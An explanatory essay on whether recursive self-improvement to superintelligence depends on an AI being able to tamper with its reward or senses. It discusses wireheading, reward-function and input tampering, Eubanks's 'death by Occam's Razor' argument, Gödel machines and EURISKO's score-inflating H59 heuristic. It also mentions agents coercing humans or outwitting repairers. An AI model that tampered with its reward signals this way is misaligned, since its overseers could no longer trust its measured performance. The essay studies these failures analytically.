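# Whether a self-improving AI could reach superintelligence if it cannot alter its own sensory inputs

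## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI changes itself or its successor in ways that make it better at making further such changes. Since the 1960s, writers on AI have asked whether this process could make a machine superintelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A few of these writers argued that a machine that can rewrite itself could presumably also rewrite the part of itself that registers success, or the senses through which it learns how it is doing, and that it might then have no reason to get better at anything. On this view, an AI without the power to deceive itself would also lack the power to improve itself very far. The question is whether an AI that cannot alter its own sensory inputs could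 still improve itself to superintelligence.

### An agent and its reward

In AI research an agent is a system that goes round a loop of observation, evaluation and action. Take a mining robot whose designers pay it by an ore gauge. Cameras show the robot the rock face, and a scale under its hopper weighs whatever the hopper holds; these readings are its observations. A short program converts the scale's reading, say 40 kilograms, into a number, say 40. That number is the reward, and working it out is the evaluation. A much larger program chooses the robot's movements so as to make the reward large. It can do this by learning, which means repeating more often whatever movements came before high numbers, or by planning, which means predicting the number that each possible movement would lead to and picking the best. The robot moves, the rock face and the hopper change, and the loop begins again.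 (A more elaborate robot of this kind is the hero of an essay by Eubanks (2012), *Is Intelligence Self-Limiting?*)

The reward in this picture is physical, just as the ore is. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that even a board game score, which seems abstract, has to come from some sensor or set of transistors. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the part that produces the reward the "implemented reward function", which helps distinguish it from what the designers intended.

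The reward can be written as *R*(*O*(*w*)), where *w* is the true state of the mine, *O*(*w*) is the scale's reading of it, and *R* is the short program that turns the reading into a reward. The designers hope that the robot will raise the reward by digging, which changes *w*. But the reward would also rise if something changed *O*, by jamming the scale at its maximum, or changed *R*, by editing the program to return 1,000 for every reading.

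### Self-improvement that feeds on itself

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.

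Good's argument establishes what the machine could do. An actual explosion also requires that the machine would do it, which depends on what it is trying to achieve. Good also left open whether the better machine is the old one rewritten or a new one that the old one builds alongside itself. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) noticed that this difference tends to disappear, because after enough generations most of the original code is gone and it is hard to say what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. He suggested treating the process as one system creating a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

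Self-modification is broader and covers any change a system makes to its own code, weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), hardware, goals or memory. Most such changes do not lead to continued improvement. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Applying it to its own code might make it 20 percent faster the first time and 3 percent faster the second, with no gain after a few more rounds. The program is then faster but no better at finding improvements.

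*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement. In a weakly self-improving process, a constant improver works on a growing stock of material. Yudkowsky's example is human culture, in which knowledge has accumulated at an accelerating rate because each discovery makes others easier, while human brains have stayed much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains improve the improver itself. He called an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement a "seed AI", and he expected it to need considerable general intelligence before the feedback became significant. *Recursive self improvement*, a glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, says that each step of such a process yields exponentially more improvement than the one before. Yudkowsky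 was more cautious, and thought the analogy with human culture could not establish an exponential rate as either a minimum in the early stages or a maximum in the later ones.

Each round of self-improvement also requires an evaluator. If the mining robot drafts a new version of its planning program, the evaluator determines whether the draft is better than the original. The evaluator may be a set of tests, another AI model acting as judge, or the reward function itself. The comparison is hard. Yampolskiy asks how one should compare two systems when one is better at chess and the other at poker, and he points out that nobody knows how to test intelligence above the tester's own level. A self-improving system therefore depends on its inputs for information both about the world and about whether its last change worked.

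In 2015 Yampolskiy called recursive self-improvement a purely theoretical concept with no working example. AI companies have since handed much of their programming to their own models. Anthropic has reported that, as of May 2026, its model Claude generated more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, although human review of that code had become a new bottleneck. Because people are still involved, this is closer to what Yampolskiy calls indirect recursive improvement than to direct improvement, in which the system makes all the changes itself.

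### A signal and a goal about the world

Much of the disagreement over self-deceiving machines stems from different views of what the machine is trying to achieve. A reward is a number the machine receives, while a utility function is a rule for ranking outcomes, which can include states of the world and states of the machine's own instruments.

Two mining robots could have identical hardware but planners that maximise different things. Robot A's planner picks the plan it expects to produce the highest reward, so it maximises *R*(*O*(*w*)). Robot B's planner picks the plan it expects to bring the most ore out of the ground, so it maximises *U*(*w*), a function of the mine itself. On an ordinary day both robots dig, and an onlooker could not tell them apart. They would behave differently if they could jam the scale at 500. Digging all day would yield 40 kilograms of ore and a reading of 40,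 while jamming the scale would yield no ore and a reading of 500. Robot A would jam the scale. Robot B would keep digging, because it predicts that jamming would leave it with no ore and a misleading instrument.

Robot B still needs the scale because it has no other way to find out how much ore it has raised. B uses the reading as evidence of that amount, whereas A's goal is the reading itself. B has no reason to break the scale, but if the scale breaks on its own, B can be wrong about the amount.

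*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) gives a short example of the same contrast, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Developers might specify a reward of +1 if a diamond *appears* to be in the vault, or +1 if a diamond *is* in the vault. They cannot enforce the second rule with a camera alone. Even if they write a rule about the world, training may not produce a machine whose goals concern the world itself, so real systems may not resemble robot B just because their designers want them to.

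### Wireheading

The word for what robot A does goes back to experiments on rats. According to *James Olds* (1999), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir, Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst. Further tests followed in a Skinner chamber, a box in which an animal can work for a reward, and *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the result. Some of Olds's rats pressed a lever for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a Macmillan textbook illustration that takes its figures from Olds's 1956 account. A rat normally has to find and eat food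 to get this kind of reinforcement, but the electrode provided it without food.

The term "wirehead" comes from the science fiction writer Larry Niven. In *Death by Ecstasy* (1969) and later stories, a wirehead is someone with an implant that sends current to the pleasure centre of the brain. Wireheads usually die because they neglect everything else.

AI researchers borrowed the term "wireheading" for machines that raise their measured reward by interfering with how it is measured or computed, without achieving what it was meant to measure. Usage varies a little. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the word only for an agent that rewrites the code of its reward function and has a separate term for one that falsifies the function's inputs, whereas *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies it to any manipulation of the measuring apparatus. The wider sense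 fits a question about sensory inputs, because the robot gets the same undeserved number from a jammed scale as from an edited program.

Wireheading is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. Most reward hacking leaves the system that measures the score alone. In 2016, OpenAI trained an algorithm to play a racing game called CoastRunners, and it learned to circle through the same three targets for points instead of finishing the race. The scoring worked as its programmers had written it, but points were a poor stand-in for racing. Super Mario World, by contrast, has a flaw that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses this flaw to illustrate how an agent could, in theory, program a higher score for itself directly. That would be wireheading, because the score would no longer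 measure anything that happened in the game.

The two problems need different repairs. To fix the boat that goes in circles, designers need a better measure of racing. A better measure is useless against the agent that edits its score, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes strengthening the software and hardware that compute the reward. The line between the two problems is not always sharp. Suppose the AI guarding the vault lets the diamond go and props a photograph of it in front of the camera. The same act exploits a bad rule if the written rule required the appearance of a diamond, but tampers with the inputs to a good rule if it required a diamond.

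### Would it, and could it?

Many fears about catastrophe from advanced AI involve an intelligence explosion, in which a system improves itself faster than people can understand or correct it and might permanently escape their control. Suppose that any machine able to improve itself can also falsify its own reward, and that machines with this ability use it and then lose interest in everything else. Self-improvement would then stop once a machine reached that point. Yampolskiy lists this behavior, called wireheading, among the obstacles to recursive self-improvement for roughly this reason. If a machine could improve itself without being able to falsify its reward, people worried about runaway AI could not rely on wireheading to stop it.

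Even the reassuring case carries some risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that a wireheading agent has an incentive to coerce or harm a human who helps deliver its reward.

To make the claim testable, "cannot alter its own sensory inputs" has to mean that the AI cannot falsify them by breaking the link between a reading and the thing it measures. A strict reading of the phrase would also forbid the robot to fit a sharper camera or a more accurate scale, yet new senses, such as one for perceiving program code directly, are among the advantages Yudkowsky expects machine minds to have over human ones. Nor can the phrase rule out every influence on what the robot sees, because the robot changes its observations each time it turns its head. "Cannot" also has to mean that the robot is unable to falsify its inputs, not just unwilling. A robot whose scale sits in a locked room meets that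 condition, but Robot B, which could jam the scale and has no wish to, does not.

People often confuse two questions. Would an AI that can falsify its sensory inputs keep improving itself? And could an AI that can't falsify them improve itself beyond a modest level? The first is about motives, and robots A and B already suggest that different agents may behave differently. The second is about which parts of itself a system must be able to change to keep improving, and whether these include its sensory inputs. According to the dependence argument, which has four premises, the answer to both questions is no.

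An answer to one of these questions does not settle the other. Even if robot A would jam its scale and give up mining as soon as it learned how, it might still improve if the scale were locked in a room and it could redesign its planner and drill, since mining would then be its only way to get a higher reading. The lock would prevent improvement only if the robot needed to change the scale in order to improve. Yampolskiy listed this issue as unsettled in 2015, asking whether a recursively self-improving system must be able to modify any part of its code, or whether some portions, such as its encoded goals and the module that verifies its changes, must stay the same from one generation to the next.

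## The argument that self-improvement and self-deception come together

David Eubanks came to this subject through organisations. On a blog about higher education, he asked whether any single intelligent system, such as a government, a university or a machine, could survive indefinitely, and he came to doubt it. He thought a system clever enough to redesign itself would end up redesigning the part that registers how well it is doing. His writings contain most of the dependence argument, but he told it as a story about a robot and never set it out as premises.

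### Robot 0x2A

The robot in Eubanks's essay, 0x2A, belongs to a crew of machines that mine rare minerals on asteroids without human help. A damaged robot takes itself to a repair shop, where it has a parts fabricator and complete access to its own designs. It can also invent and install new designs. Each robot has a motivator, a component that computes a reward, which Eubanks compares to joy. The reward depends on how much ore the robot mines, how good the ore is, how much energy the work takes and how much damage the robot suffers.

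At first the reward works as the designers intended. 0x2A keeps upgrading its hardware and software because solving problems better lets it mine more ore, which brings more reward. As it learns more about its own design, it finds loopholes that let it collect the reward while producing less ore. This is still ordinary reward hacking, since the motivator runs as its designers built it. After becoming much more capable, 0x2A works out how to write values directly into the motivator's inputs, and the motivator registers mining that never took place. The robot then stops improving itself and prunes away its parts until nothing functional remains. Eubanks does not explain the pruning, but presumably a drill and a planner are only a burden to a robot that no longer needs ore.

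The access that lets 0x2A install a better planner also lets it alter its motivator, and the intelligence that makes it a better miner also lets it see that altering the motivator is simpler than mining. Eubanks generalises from this that a sufficiently intelligent system can solve any problem posed by an internal motivation more simply by changing the motivational signal than by acting on the world. Both solutions leave the system in the same satisfied internal state, so he thinks the rational choice is the simpler one. He calls the result "death by Occam's Razor", after the principle that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations.

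In an earlier blog post, *Self-Limiting Intelligence* (2011), Eubanks argued that any system that can change itself can interfere with its own signals, because signals are pure information. He compared them to pain. A stubbed toe sends a message that the last action was a bad one, and an anaesthetic can block the message without healing the toe. People already interfere with their signals in small ways, with painkillers, artificial sweeteners and contraception. In his view, they don't go further because they cannot yet rewrite themselves completely. The 2012 essay imagines an app called OS/You, which has a slider for every mental state. Someone who wanted to lose weight could use it to change how they felt about their appearance instead of dieting.

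In *The Singularity and the Fixed Point*, a column for MIT Technology Review published three years before that essay, the brain engineer Boyden (2009) worried about the same weakness. He wrote that options that only simulate satisfying a motive can hijack it, as in drug addiction. A series of machines that each design a smarter successor could therefore "sputter out" instead of leading to an intelligence explosion, unless each machine also passed on a lasting desire to continue. Boyden compared this ending to a fixed point in mathematics, a value that a function returns unchanged. If you keep halving a number, for example, you get closer and closer to zero, and half of zero is zero.

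### The odds of surviving an upgrade

Eubanks's central conjecture is that each upgrade to intelligence brings some chance that the system will subvert its own motivation and fatally decline. He called this decline "MOOF", reversing "FOOM", the word Yudkowsky and others had used for a runaway increase in intelligence.

The 2011 post argues that a robot cannot remove this danger by testing each upgrade in simulation before installing it. If the robot's model of itself were perfect, it would also predict whether the robot installs the upgrade, so the robot could not use the prediction to decide. If the model were only approximate, the robot could use it to decide, but the prediction might be wrong. Eubanks also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in some specified way. No universal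 test can therefore determine whether a change will eventually prove fatal. The theorem leaves room for proofs about particular programs, so a robot could still limit itself to changes that it can verify. Otherwise it has to make the change and see what happens. A colony of bacteria can recover after bad mutations kill 99 percent of its members, but a single robot that makes a fatal change does not survive to learn from it.

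A small risk at each upgrade adds up quickly if it stays roughly constant. If every upgrade carried a 5 percent chance of fatal decline, the chance of surviving *n* upgrades would be 0.95^*n*, which is about 8 percent for 50 upgrades. But if the first upgrade carried a 5 percent risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the machine would have about a 90 percent chance of never declining, however many upgrades it made. Eubanks gives no numbers, but his story implies that the danger grows, because a smarter robot understands its motivator better.

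He derives a limit from the conjecture, the "Frontier of Occam", which is the highest level of intelligence a system can sustain. This is a stronger claim than the conjecture. A constant 5 percent risk at each upgrade makes a long run of upgrades unlikely, but a lucky machine could still get arbitrarily far. There is a real ceiling only if decline becomes practically certain once a machine understands itself well enough.

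Eubanks allows that some minds might refuse the easy option of self-deception, and that an overriding caution against self-change could protect them, but he adds that this caution "also eliminates any possibility of FOOM-like advance". This is the closest he comes to saying that an AI unable to deceive itself is also unable to improve itself very far. That conclusion follows directly only for a machine that is cautious about *all* self-change. The essay does not discuss a robot that refuses to touch its motivator but is willing to change everything else.

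Eubanks's other writings recommend something milder. The 2011 post advises organisations to be conservative about changing their signals and models, and to have outsiders audit them. In *Cracks in Reality* (2012), a follow-up to the robot story, he wrote that a self-modifying system needs a motive to prefer real solutions to illusory ones, and so has to keep checking its beliefs against reality. He doubted that institutions manage this. As one example, he cited a New York Times report on the Obama administration, which wanted drone strikes to kill fewer civilians. According to the report, the administration counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Changing the definition could lower the civilian count whether or not fewer civilians died. Eubanks thought nobody knew whether any design, for an institution or a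 machine, could make it impossible to fool.

### Populations and the silent sky

The conjecture concerns single systems, and Eubanks allows that a population might escape it. If self-modifying machines reproduced with some mutation before they declined, the population could keep producing smarter members even though every member eventually failed. He doubts this would help a population whose members share limited resources and depend on one another, because such a population succeeds or fails as a whole. He puts humanity in this category while it is confined to one planet.

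He then extends the idea to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such an old, large galaxy. He assumes that the Milky Way became hospitable 10 billion years ago and that the first spacefaring civilisation took 4 billion years to appear, which leaves 6 billion years for its descendants to spread. He also assumes that they have just finished occupying all of the galaxy's roughly 300 billion stars except our sun. Spreading from one star to 300 billion takes about 38 doublings, so each must have taken about 157 million years. Yet a trip between neighbouring stars should take no more than a few tens of thousands of years, even well below the speed of light. Eubanks explains this slow pace by proposing that civilisations usually subvert their own motivations before they can reproduce.

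This is weak support for the conjecture, as Eubanks partly concedes when he calls the evidence thin. The calculation assumes that a first civilisation existed, but intelligent life may be too rare for that. Selection also works against his explanation. In the comments on a later essay, *The Lebowski Theorem*, one reader objected that if many members of a civilisation wireheaded, those who did not would be left to spread through space. Eubanks described his argument as far from a mathematical proof and possibly "no more than another science fiction plot device".

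### A paperclip maker in the Game of Life

Commenters on LessWrong, a discussion forum for rationality and AI, tested the idea further beneath a post called *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, which asked readers for arguments about Bostrom's thesis that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. One commenter, cousin_it, described a machine that considers every possible action and mechanically picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. Another, Dmytry, replied that programmers define such a machine's goal in terms of its senses and internal representations, because it has no built-in counter of real paperclips. The machine might put one paperclip in a mirrored box and count infinitely many, or edit a few of its own if-statements to get the same result.

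cousin_it answered with an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either alive or dead. A fixed rule determines every cell's next state from the states of its neighbours. Although the rule is simple, people have built working computers out of these cells, so a program can run inside the grid and be part of the world that it acts on. A "paperclip" in this world could be any pattern of cells that the programmer cares to choose.

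The proposed program contains an exact description of the grid, including the computer the program runs on. It goes through possible outputs one at a time, looking for a proof that the output would lead to many paperclips. When it finds one, it writes that output into a register and halts. The register is connected to machinery, so the output sets off a chain of events in the grid that produces paperclips if the proof was correct. cousin_it claimed that this program would not wirehead.

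Dmytry asked why the program would not launch a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, at its own computer. The glider could change the cells that store the goal so that the goal counted as achieved. cousin_it answered that the program is like one that searches for a whole number satisfying an equation. The equation is about paperclips and does not refer to any spot inside the computer. An output that would rewrite the stored equation does not solve the equation as it stands, so the program skips it. Vladimir_Nesov added that an AI's model of the world can represent an event separately from the AI's own record of it, which allows the AI's goal to be about the event. Dmytry was not persuaded. He pointed out that many different states of the world can lead to the same state of the model, and that a computer that fills a small part of the grid cannot hold a complete copy of the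 whole grid.

Dmytry also asked, "Can your paperclipper then self improve if it can't self modify?" The program runs once and stops, and it never changes its own code. Eugine_Nier noted that it also takes no input from its surroundings. Its programmer supplied all its information about the grid in advance, so it has no senses to falsify.

cousin_it conceded part of this. The first program's single output might build a second AI that could sense and modify itself, and the first program would have designed that AI to affect the world. But cousin_it found it unsatisfying to offload the whole problem onto the first program, and admitted that nobody yet understood how an AI should sense and self-modify. Vladimir_Nesov proposed continuing the chain, with the second machine designing a third on the basis of what it observed. Eugine_Nier replied that the case for expecting paperclips at the end of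 such a chain was much weaker. Dmytry, for his part, had never denied that someone could rig a narrow program to fill the grid with a chosen pattern. Wireheading, he said, was a problem of systems that can improve themselves.

If cousin_it's reasoning is right, a powerful search for a way to change the world does not have to end in self-deception. But a full reply to Eubanks would have to describe a machine that has senses and rewrites itself but leaves its signals alone, and neither side described one. Dmytry's question is only a challenge, because the lack of a description does not show that nobody could build such a machine.

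### The Lebowski theorem

The best-known version of the idea began as a joke in 2018, when the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach tweeted that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. A blog post about the tweet, *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, contrasts it with Bostrom's thought experiment of an AI that turns the Earth and then much of space into paperclip factories. Bach's AI would see how much work that involves and alter itself so that it no longer cared about paperclips. The post also quotes an earlier version of the idea from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which a dim machine does as its owners ask, but a bright one first considers whether it would be easier to do the task or get out of it.

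Other people have since treated the theorem as a serious claim about risk. The essay *The Lebowski Theorem* reconstructs, without endorsing it, the argument that for any agent that maximises a utility function, wireheading is easier than any plan that would wipe out humanity as a side effect. According to this argument, an AI that could convert the solar system into paperclips could surely bribe someone to change its source code, or aim gamma rays at the part of its memory that holds the score.

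The essay acknowledges that most safety researchers reject this, because they expect an advanced agent to know that a doctored score does not count. The essay's imagined defender of the theorem makes a good point in reply. The same researchers say it is extremely hard to give a machine a goal that captures what people mean, so they should not expect it to be easy to give a machine a goal exact enough to exclude every form of cheating. A designer's idea of "really winning at chess" can get lost in training just as the idea of "no harm to humans" can.

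One reader of the essay asked whether the word "harder" assumes a lazy AI. A program that maximises reward would avoid a harder plan only if it takes longer, yields less or is more likely to fail. The theorem is therefore more plausible as the claim that tampering would bring a larger reward, sooner and more reliably, than any project in the outside world.

Even so, Bach's sentence describes what an already superintelligent AI would do with its abilities, and does not imply that the AI could never have acquired them. To argue that wireheading *prevents* superintelligence, one has to show that it happens before an AI becomes superintelligent.

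*Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a forum post whose author claims no expertise, does place it earlier. The author asks why a self-modifying agent would not simply increase the number that represents its reward, and suggests that the most common failure in developing advanced AI would be a system that "bricks" itself, or stops responding to commands and loses interest in everything but its reward. To get past that point, developers would have to make the reward increasingly hard for the agent to reach. But these safeguards become less effective as the agent becomes more intelligent, until it breaks through them and bricks itself anyway.

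### The four premises

These writers each supply a piece of the dependence argument. Put together, its premises are:

1. Self-improvement up to superintelligence requires the power to rewrite any part of oneself.
2. The power to rewrite any part of oneself includes power over one's reward and senses.
3. An agent with power over its reward and senses will falsify its reward, because this is easier than earning it.
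4. An agent that has falsified its reward stops improving.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that an AI cannot bootstrap (reach superintelligence by improving itself) without power over its reward and senses. This holds whatever the AI's motives.

Premises 3 and 4 extend the argument to AIs that can alter their own inputs. Any AI capable of bootstrapping can rewrite every part of itself (premise 1), so it can alter its reward and senses (premise 2). It will therefore falsify its reward (premise 3) and then stop improving (premise 4). Premises 3 and 4 are enough to show that a particular AI will stop if we already know it can alter its inputs, but all four are needed to show that every AI capable of bootstrapping will fail to do it.

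The two halves of the argument have opposite practical consequences if only one of them is true. If premises 1 and 2 are true but premise 3 is false, preventing an AI from altering its sensors and its reward would keep it from becoming superintelligent, which would give people who fear runaway AI a fairly simple safeguard. If premises 3 and 4 are true but premise 1 is false, the same restriction would prevent the self-deception that would otherwise have stopped the AI from becoming superintelligent.

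Premise 1 depends on the words "any part". If a robot could keep rewriting everything except two components, we could conclude nothing about its inputs, because those two might be its reward and its senses. For premise 1 to be true, any component that stays fixed must eventually limit all the others. The premise also has to cover successors, because otherwise a robot could leave itself unchanged and build a better robot, as Vladimir_Nesov proposed for the paperclip maker.

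Eubanks made premise 2 look obvious by putting the motivator inside the robot and the robot's blueprints in the repair shop. It is less obvious that a scale in a locked room is part of the robot it rewards. Premise 2 therefore requires either that the reward and the senses count as parts of the agent wherever the hardware is, or that an agent that keeps getting smarter will eventually get through any lock. The forum post about bricking relies on the second claim. Premise 2 also assumes that a robot able to install a more accurate scale could just as well install one that always reads 500.

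Premise 3 depends on more conditions. The agent must discover that tampering is possible and be able to do it before anyone intervenes. It must also count a falsified reward as a success, as robot A does but robot B does not. How easy tampering is matters only if this last condition holds. The premise is also more definite than Eubanks's conjecture, which is only that each upgrade carries a chance of decline. If falsification is merely likely, the argument can show at most that bootstrapping is unlikely.

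Premise 4 requires that an agent with a falsified reward has no further use for intelligence. That would be wrong if the agent wanted to keep its reward high for as long as possible and needed to outwit the people who might come to repair it. The argument also requires the decline to begin before the agent becomes superintelligent, and 0x2A goes through several upgrades before it learns to cheat. Eubanks never estimates where the Frontier of Occam lies for a machine, but he thinks that individual humans have not reached it yet and that human civilisation as a whole has already passed it.

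## Whether a system can be free to improve itself yet unable to alter its reward or senses

A rule against altering one's own sensory inputs could forbid four things. The narrowest version forbids the mining robot from changing its log of past scale readings, for example by turning a 40 into a 400. Another forbids it from changing the short program that turns readings into reward. A broader version forbids tampering with the scale or what goes onto it, so the robot may neither jam the mechanism nor fill the hopper with gravel. The broadest forbids all influence on the reading, which no working robot could obey.

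Gravel is the difficult case because the arm loads it into the hopper with the same movement it uses for ore, and the scale weighs both correctly. But the designers wanted the reading to measure ore, and after a load of gravel it no longer does. Someone who inspected the arm, the scale and the code could not tell which load was the cheat without also knowing what the reading was for. So before anyone can ask whether the robot can break the link between a reading and what it measures, the designers have to say what it should measure.

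*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* defines tampering with a reward function as making one of the conditions fail under which designers expect the function to match their intentions. One such condition is that the agent leaves the source code alone. The standard mathematical description of an agent and its environment doesn't specify these conditions, or which part of the environment counts as the reward function, so nobody can tell from that description alone whether the agent has tampered.

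### Two targets and one diagram

The same paper distinguishes two kinds of tampering. Reward-function tampering changes *R*, the program that computes the robot's reward, and input tampering changes *O*, the readings that this program receives. Editing the log counts as input tampering if the reward program reads from it.

A less obvious way for an agent to tamper with its reward function is to skew the human feedback used to train it. Designers often train reward functions on such feedback instead of writing them by hand, so the agent can change the function without touching its code. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples of reward-function tampering, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, which replaces the reward function with one that always returns the maximum.

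The paper draws these possibilities as causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In one diagram, a path runs from the agent's first action to the next state of the world, and from there to the reward. Designers want the robot to raise its reward along this path, by digging and so changing the mine. A second path runs from the same action to the reward function in force at the next moment, and from there to the same reward. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path from one of its actions to a reward. The second path therefore shows that tampering with the reward function might increase the reward, though it doesn't prove that it would.

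To make the agent unable to tamper with its reward function, designers would have to delete the arrow from the action to the function, but that would not be enough. In the paper's model, the next reward function depends on both the agent's action and the current state of the world, so the agent could still change the function indirectly by changing the world. For example, a robot without the password to its reward program might still reach the computer with its drill.

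The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two floor tiles set the reward for each rock and each diamond, and stepping on a tile switches its value between −1 and +1. The designers want only diamonds, but an agent that maximises its reward will set both values to +1 and then collect everything. The game also has walls, which the agent can neither push nor cross. A wall around the two tiles would stop the agent from changing the values, and the agent could still make every move it needs to collect diamonds. But premises 1 and 2 together imply that no such wall is possible for a machine that improves itself to superintelligence.

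### A machine that can rewrite everything but its inputs

The LessWrong exchange about the paperclip maker produced no design for a self-rewriting machine that does not alter its senses. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had already described a design that comes close. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

A Gödel machine keeps everything in one long string of bits. Part of the string holds its initial software, which consists of an ordinary problem solver that deals with the environment and a second program that searches for proofs. The software also contains axioms, which are formal statements about the hardware, the costs of computing, the environment and the initial software itself. One set of axioms defines the utility function *u*, which is the machine's goal. A typical choice is the total reward that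 the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each step, *T* is the last step, and E stands for the expected value.

The machine improves itself as follows. The proof searcher tries out short programs, each of which can propose new software and build up a proof about it, one line at a time. The only instructions for extending a proof add an axiom, a valid inference from earlier lines or a direct observation of the machine's own storage. After adding a line, the searcher can check whether it has proved a statement of this form:

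*u*(switch to the new software now) > *u*(keep the present software running)

If so, it changes a single bit from 0 to 1. This transfers control to the new software, which may overwrite the problem solver, the axioms and the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the option of waiting for a better proposal, because the present software would keep searching. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. The machine often doesn't need to calculate either side exactly. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine that the machine will use for years, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worth the moment it takes to install. Because the machine can also improve the software that finds its improvements, this is strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense.

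New software cannot rewrite the variable that holds the time, which the hardware sets, or the variable that holds the inputs, which the environment supplies. It may rewrite the rest of the string, except any other bits that only the hardware can set. In a later version of the design, described in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009), the machine reads its reward from these inputs. In one sample axiom, the running total of reward goes up by 3 whenever two particular bits, which only outside inputs can change, are both 1. The machine can replace its utility function if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one, but it cannot set those two bits itself.

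Schmidhuber stresses that the machine has no unmodifiable software. Its inputs can still be unmodifiable, because they are not software. Premise 1, which requires power over "any part of oneself", does not clearly separate the two. A Gödel machine needs to read its inputs to improve, and its proof searcher may read all of them, but falsifying them would require write access.

A fixed input channel might hold back every other component if its range is limited. Suppose the robot's scale cannot register more than 500 kilograms a day. Once the robot brings in that much every day, a better drill will not increase its reward. It would then need a scale with a larger range, and fitting an accurate one would not falsify anything. Even a narrow channel can reward unlimited improvement if the reward depends on speed. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine has to prove or disprove Goldbach's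 conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and its reward is 1/*t*, where *t* is the time it takes. However fast the machine becomes, a faster version would get a larger reward.

The design is a blueprint. It shows only that a system can have full control over its software without direct control over its inputs, not how far such a machine would get. A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove to be one, and Schmidhuber concedes that in some environments it would never find a proof. Eubanks used Rice's theorem to argue that a robot cannot test its upgrades in advance. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events. Which improvements are provable in practice remains open, but if the machine got stuck because it lacked proofs,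 being able to write its own inputs would not help it find them.

The protection also does not extend to the machine's records, since the machine may copy an input into ordinary storage and change the copy. It can still influence its future inputs, because its outputs affect the environment that produces them. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which a machine earns the most reward by repeating one action that activates a pleasure centre, forever and as fast as possible. There it might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He calls such environments "uninteresting", but a mine with an easily jammed scale could be one.

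He also sees no reason why the machine should not add to its hardware, and imagines one with a 100-year life that spends 10 years building faster computers. The rule that only the environment supplies the inputs is built into the original hardware, but a machine able to build computers could presumably build one without that rule.

### The rule that signed other rules' work

Twenty years before the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat faced the same problem in a working program. He wanted it to discover new ideas and better ways of discovering them. The program, described in his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, worked on mathematics, circuit design, a space-battle game and several other subjects. It relied on heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as generalising any operation that has often been successful. EURISKO stored heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so they could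 examine and rewrite one another. Each had a score called Worth.

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat was excited but couldn't see why the rule was so valuable. After watching it closely, he found that whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a journalist's account based partly on interviews with Lenat, tells almost the same story, in which the rule searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its name in the slot that recorded their creator.

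H59 appears to be a case of input tampering. Neither account mentions any change to how EURISKO calculated Worth. The rule falsified the records of who had discovered what, which even the narrowest of the four prohibitions would have forbidden. This required no motive, because EURISKO generated variations on its rules and favoured those with high scores, and a rule that corrupted the records got a high score.

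Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. In the end he moved a small "meta-level" of code out of their reach and left the rest open to change.

At first, EURISKO fit premise 2, because the access that let its rules improve one another also let them falsify their scores. Lenat separated the two powers by protecting a small part of the program. This was justified because a program that uses its own scores to guide its search will waste time on anything with a false score.

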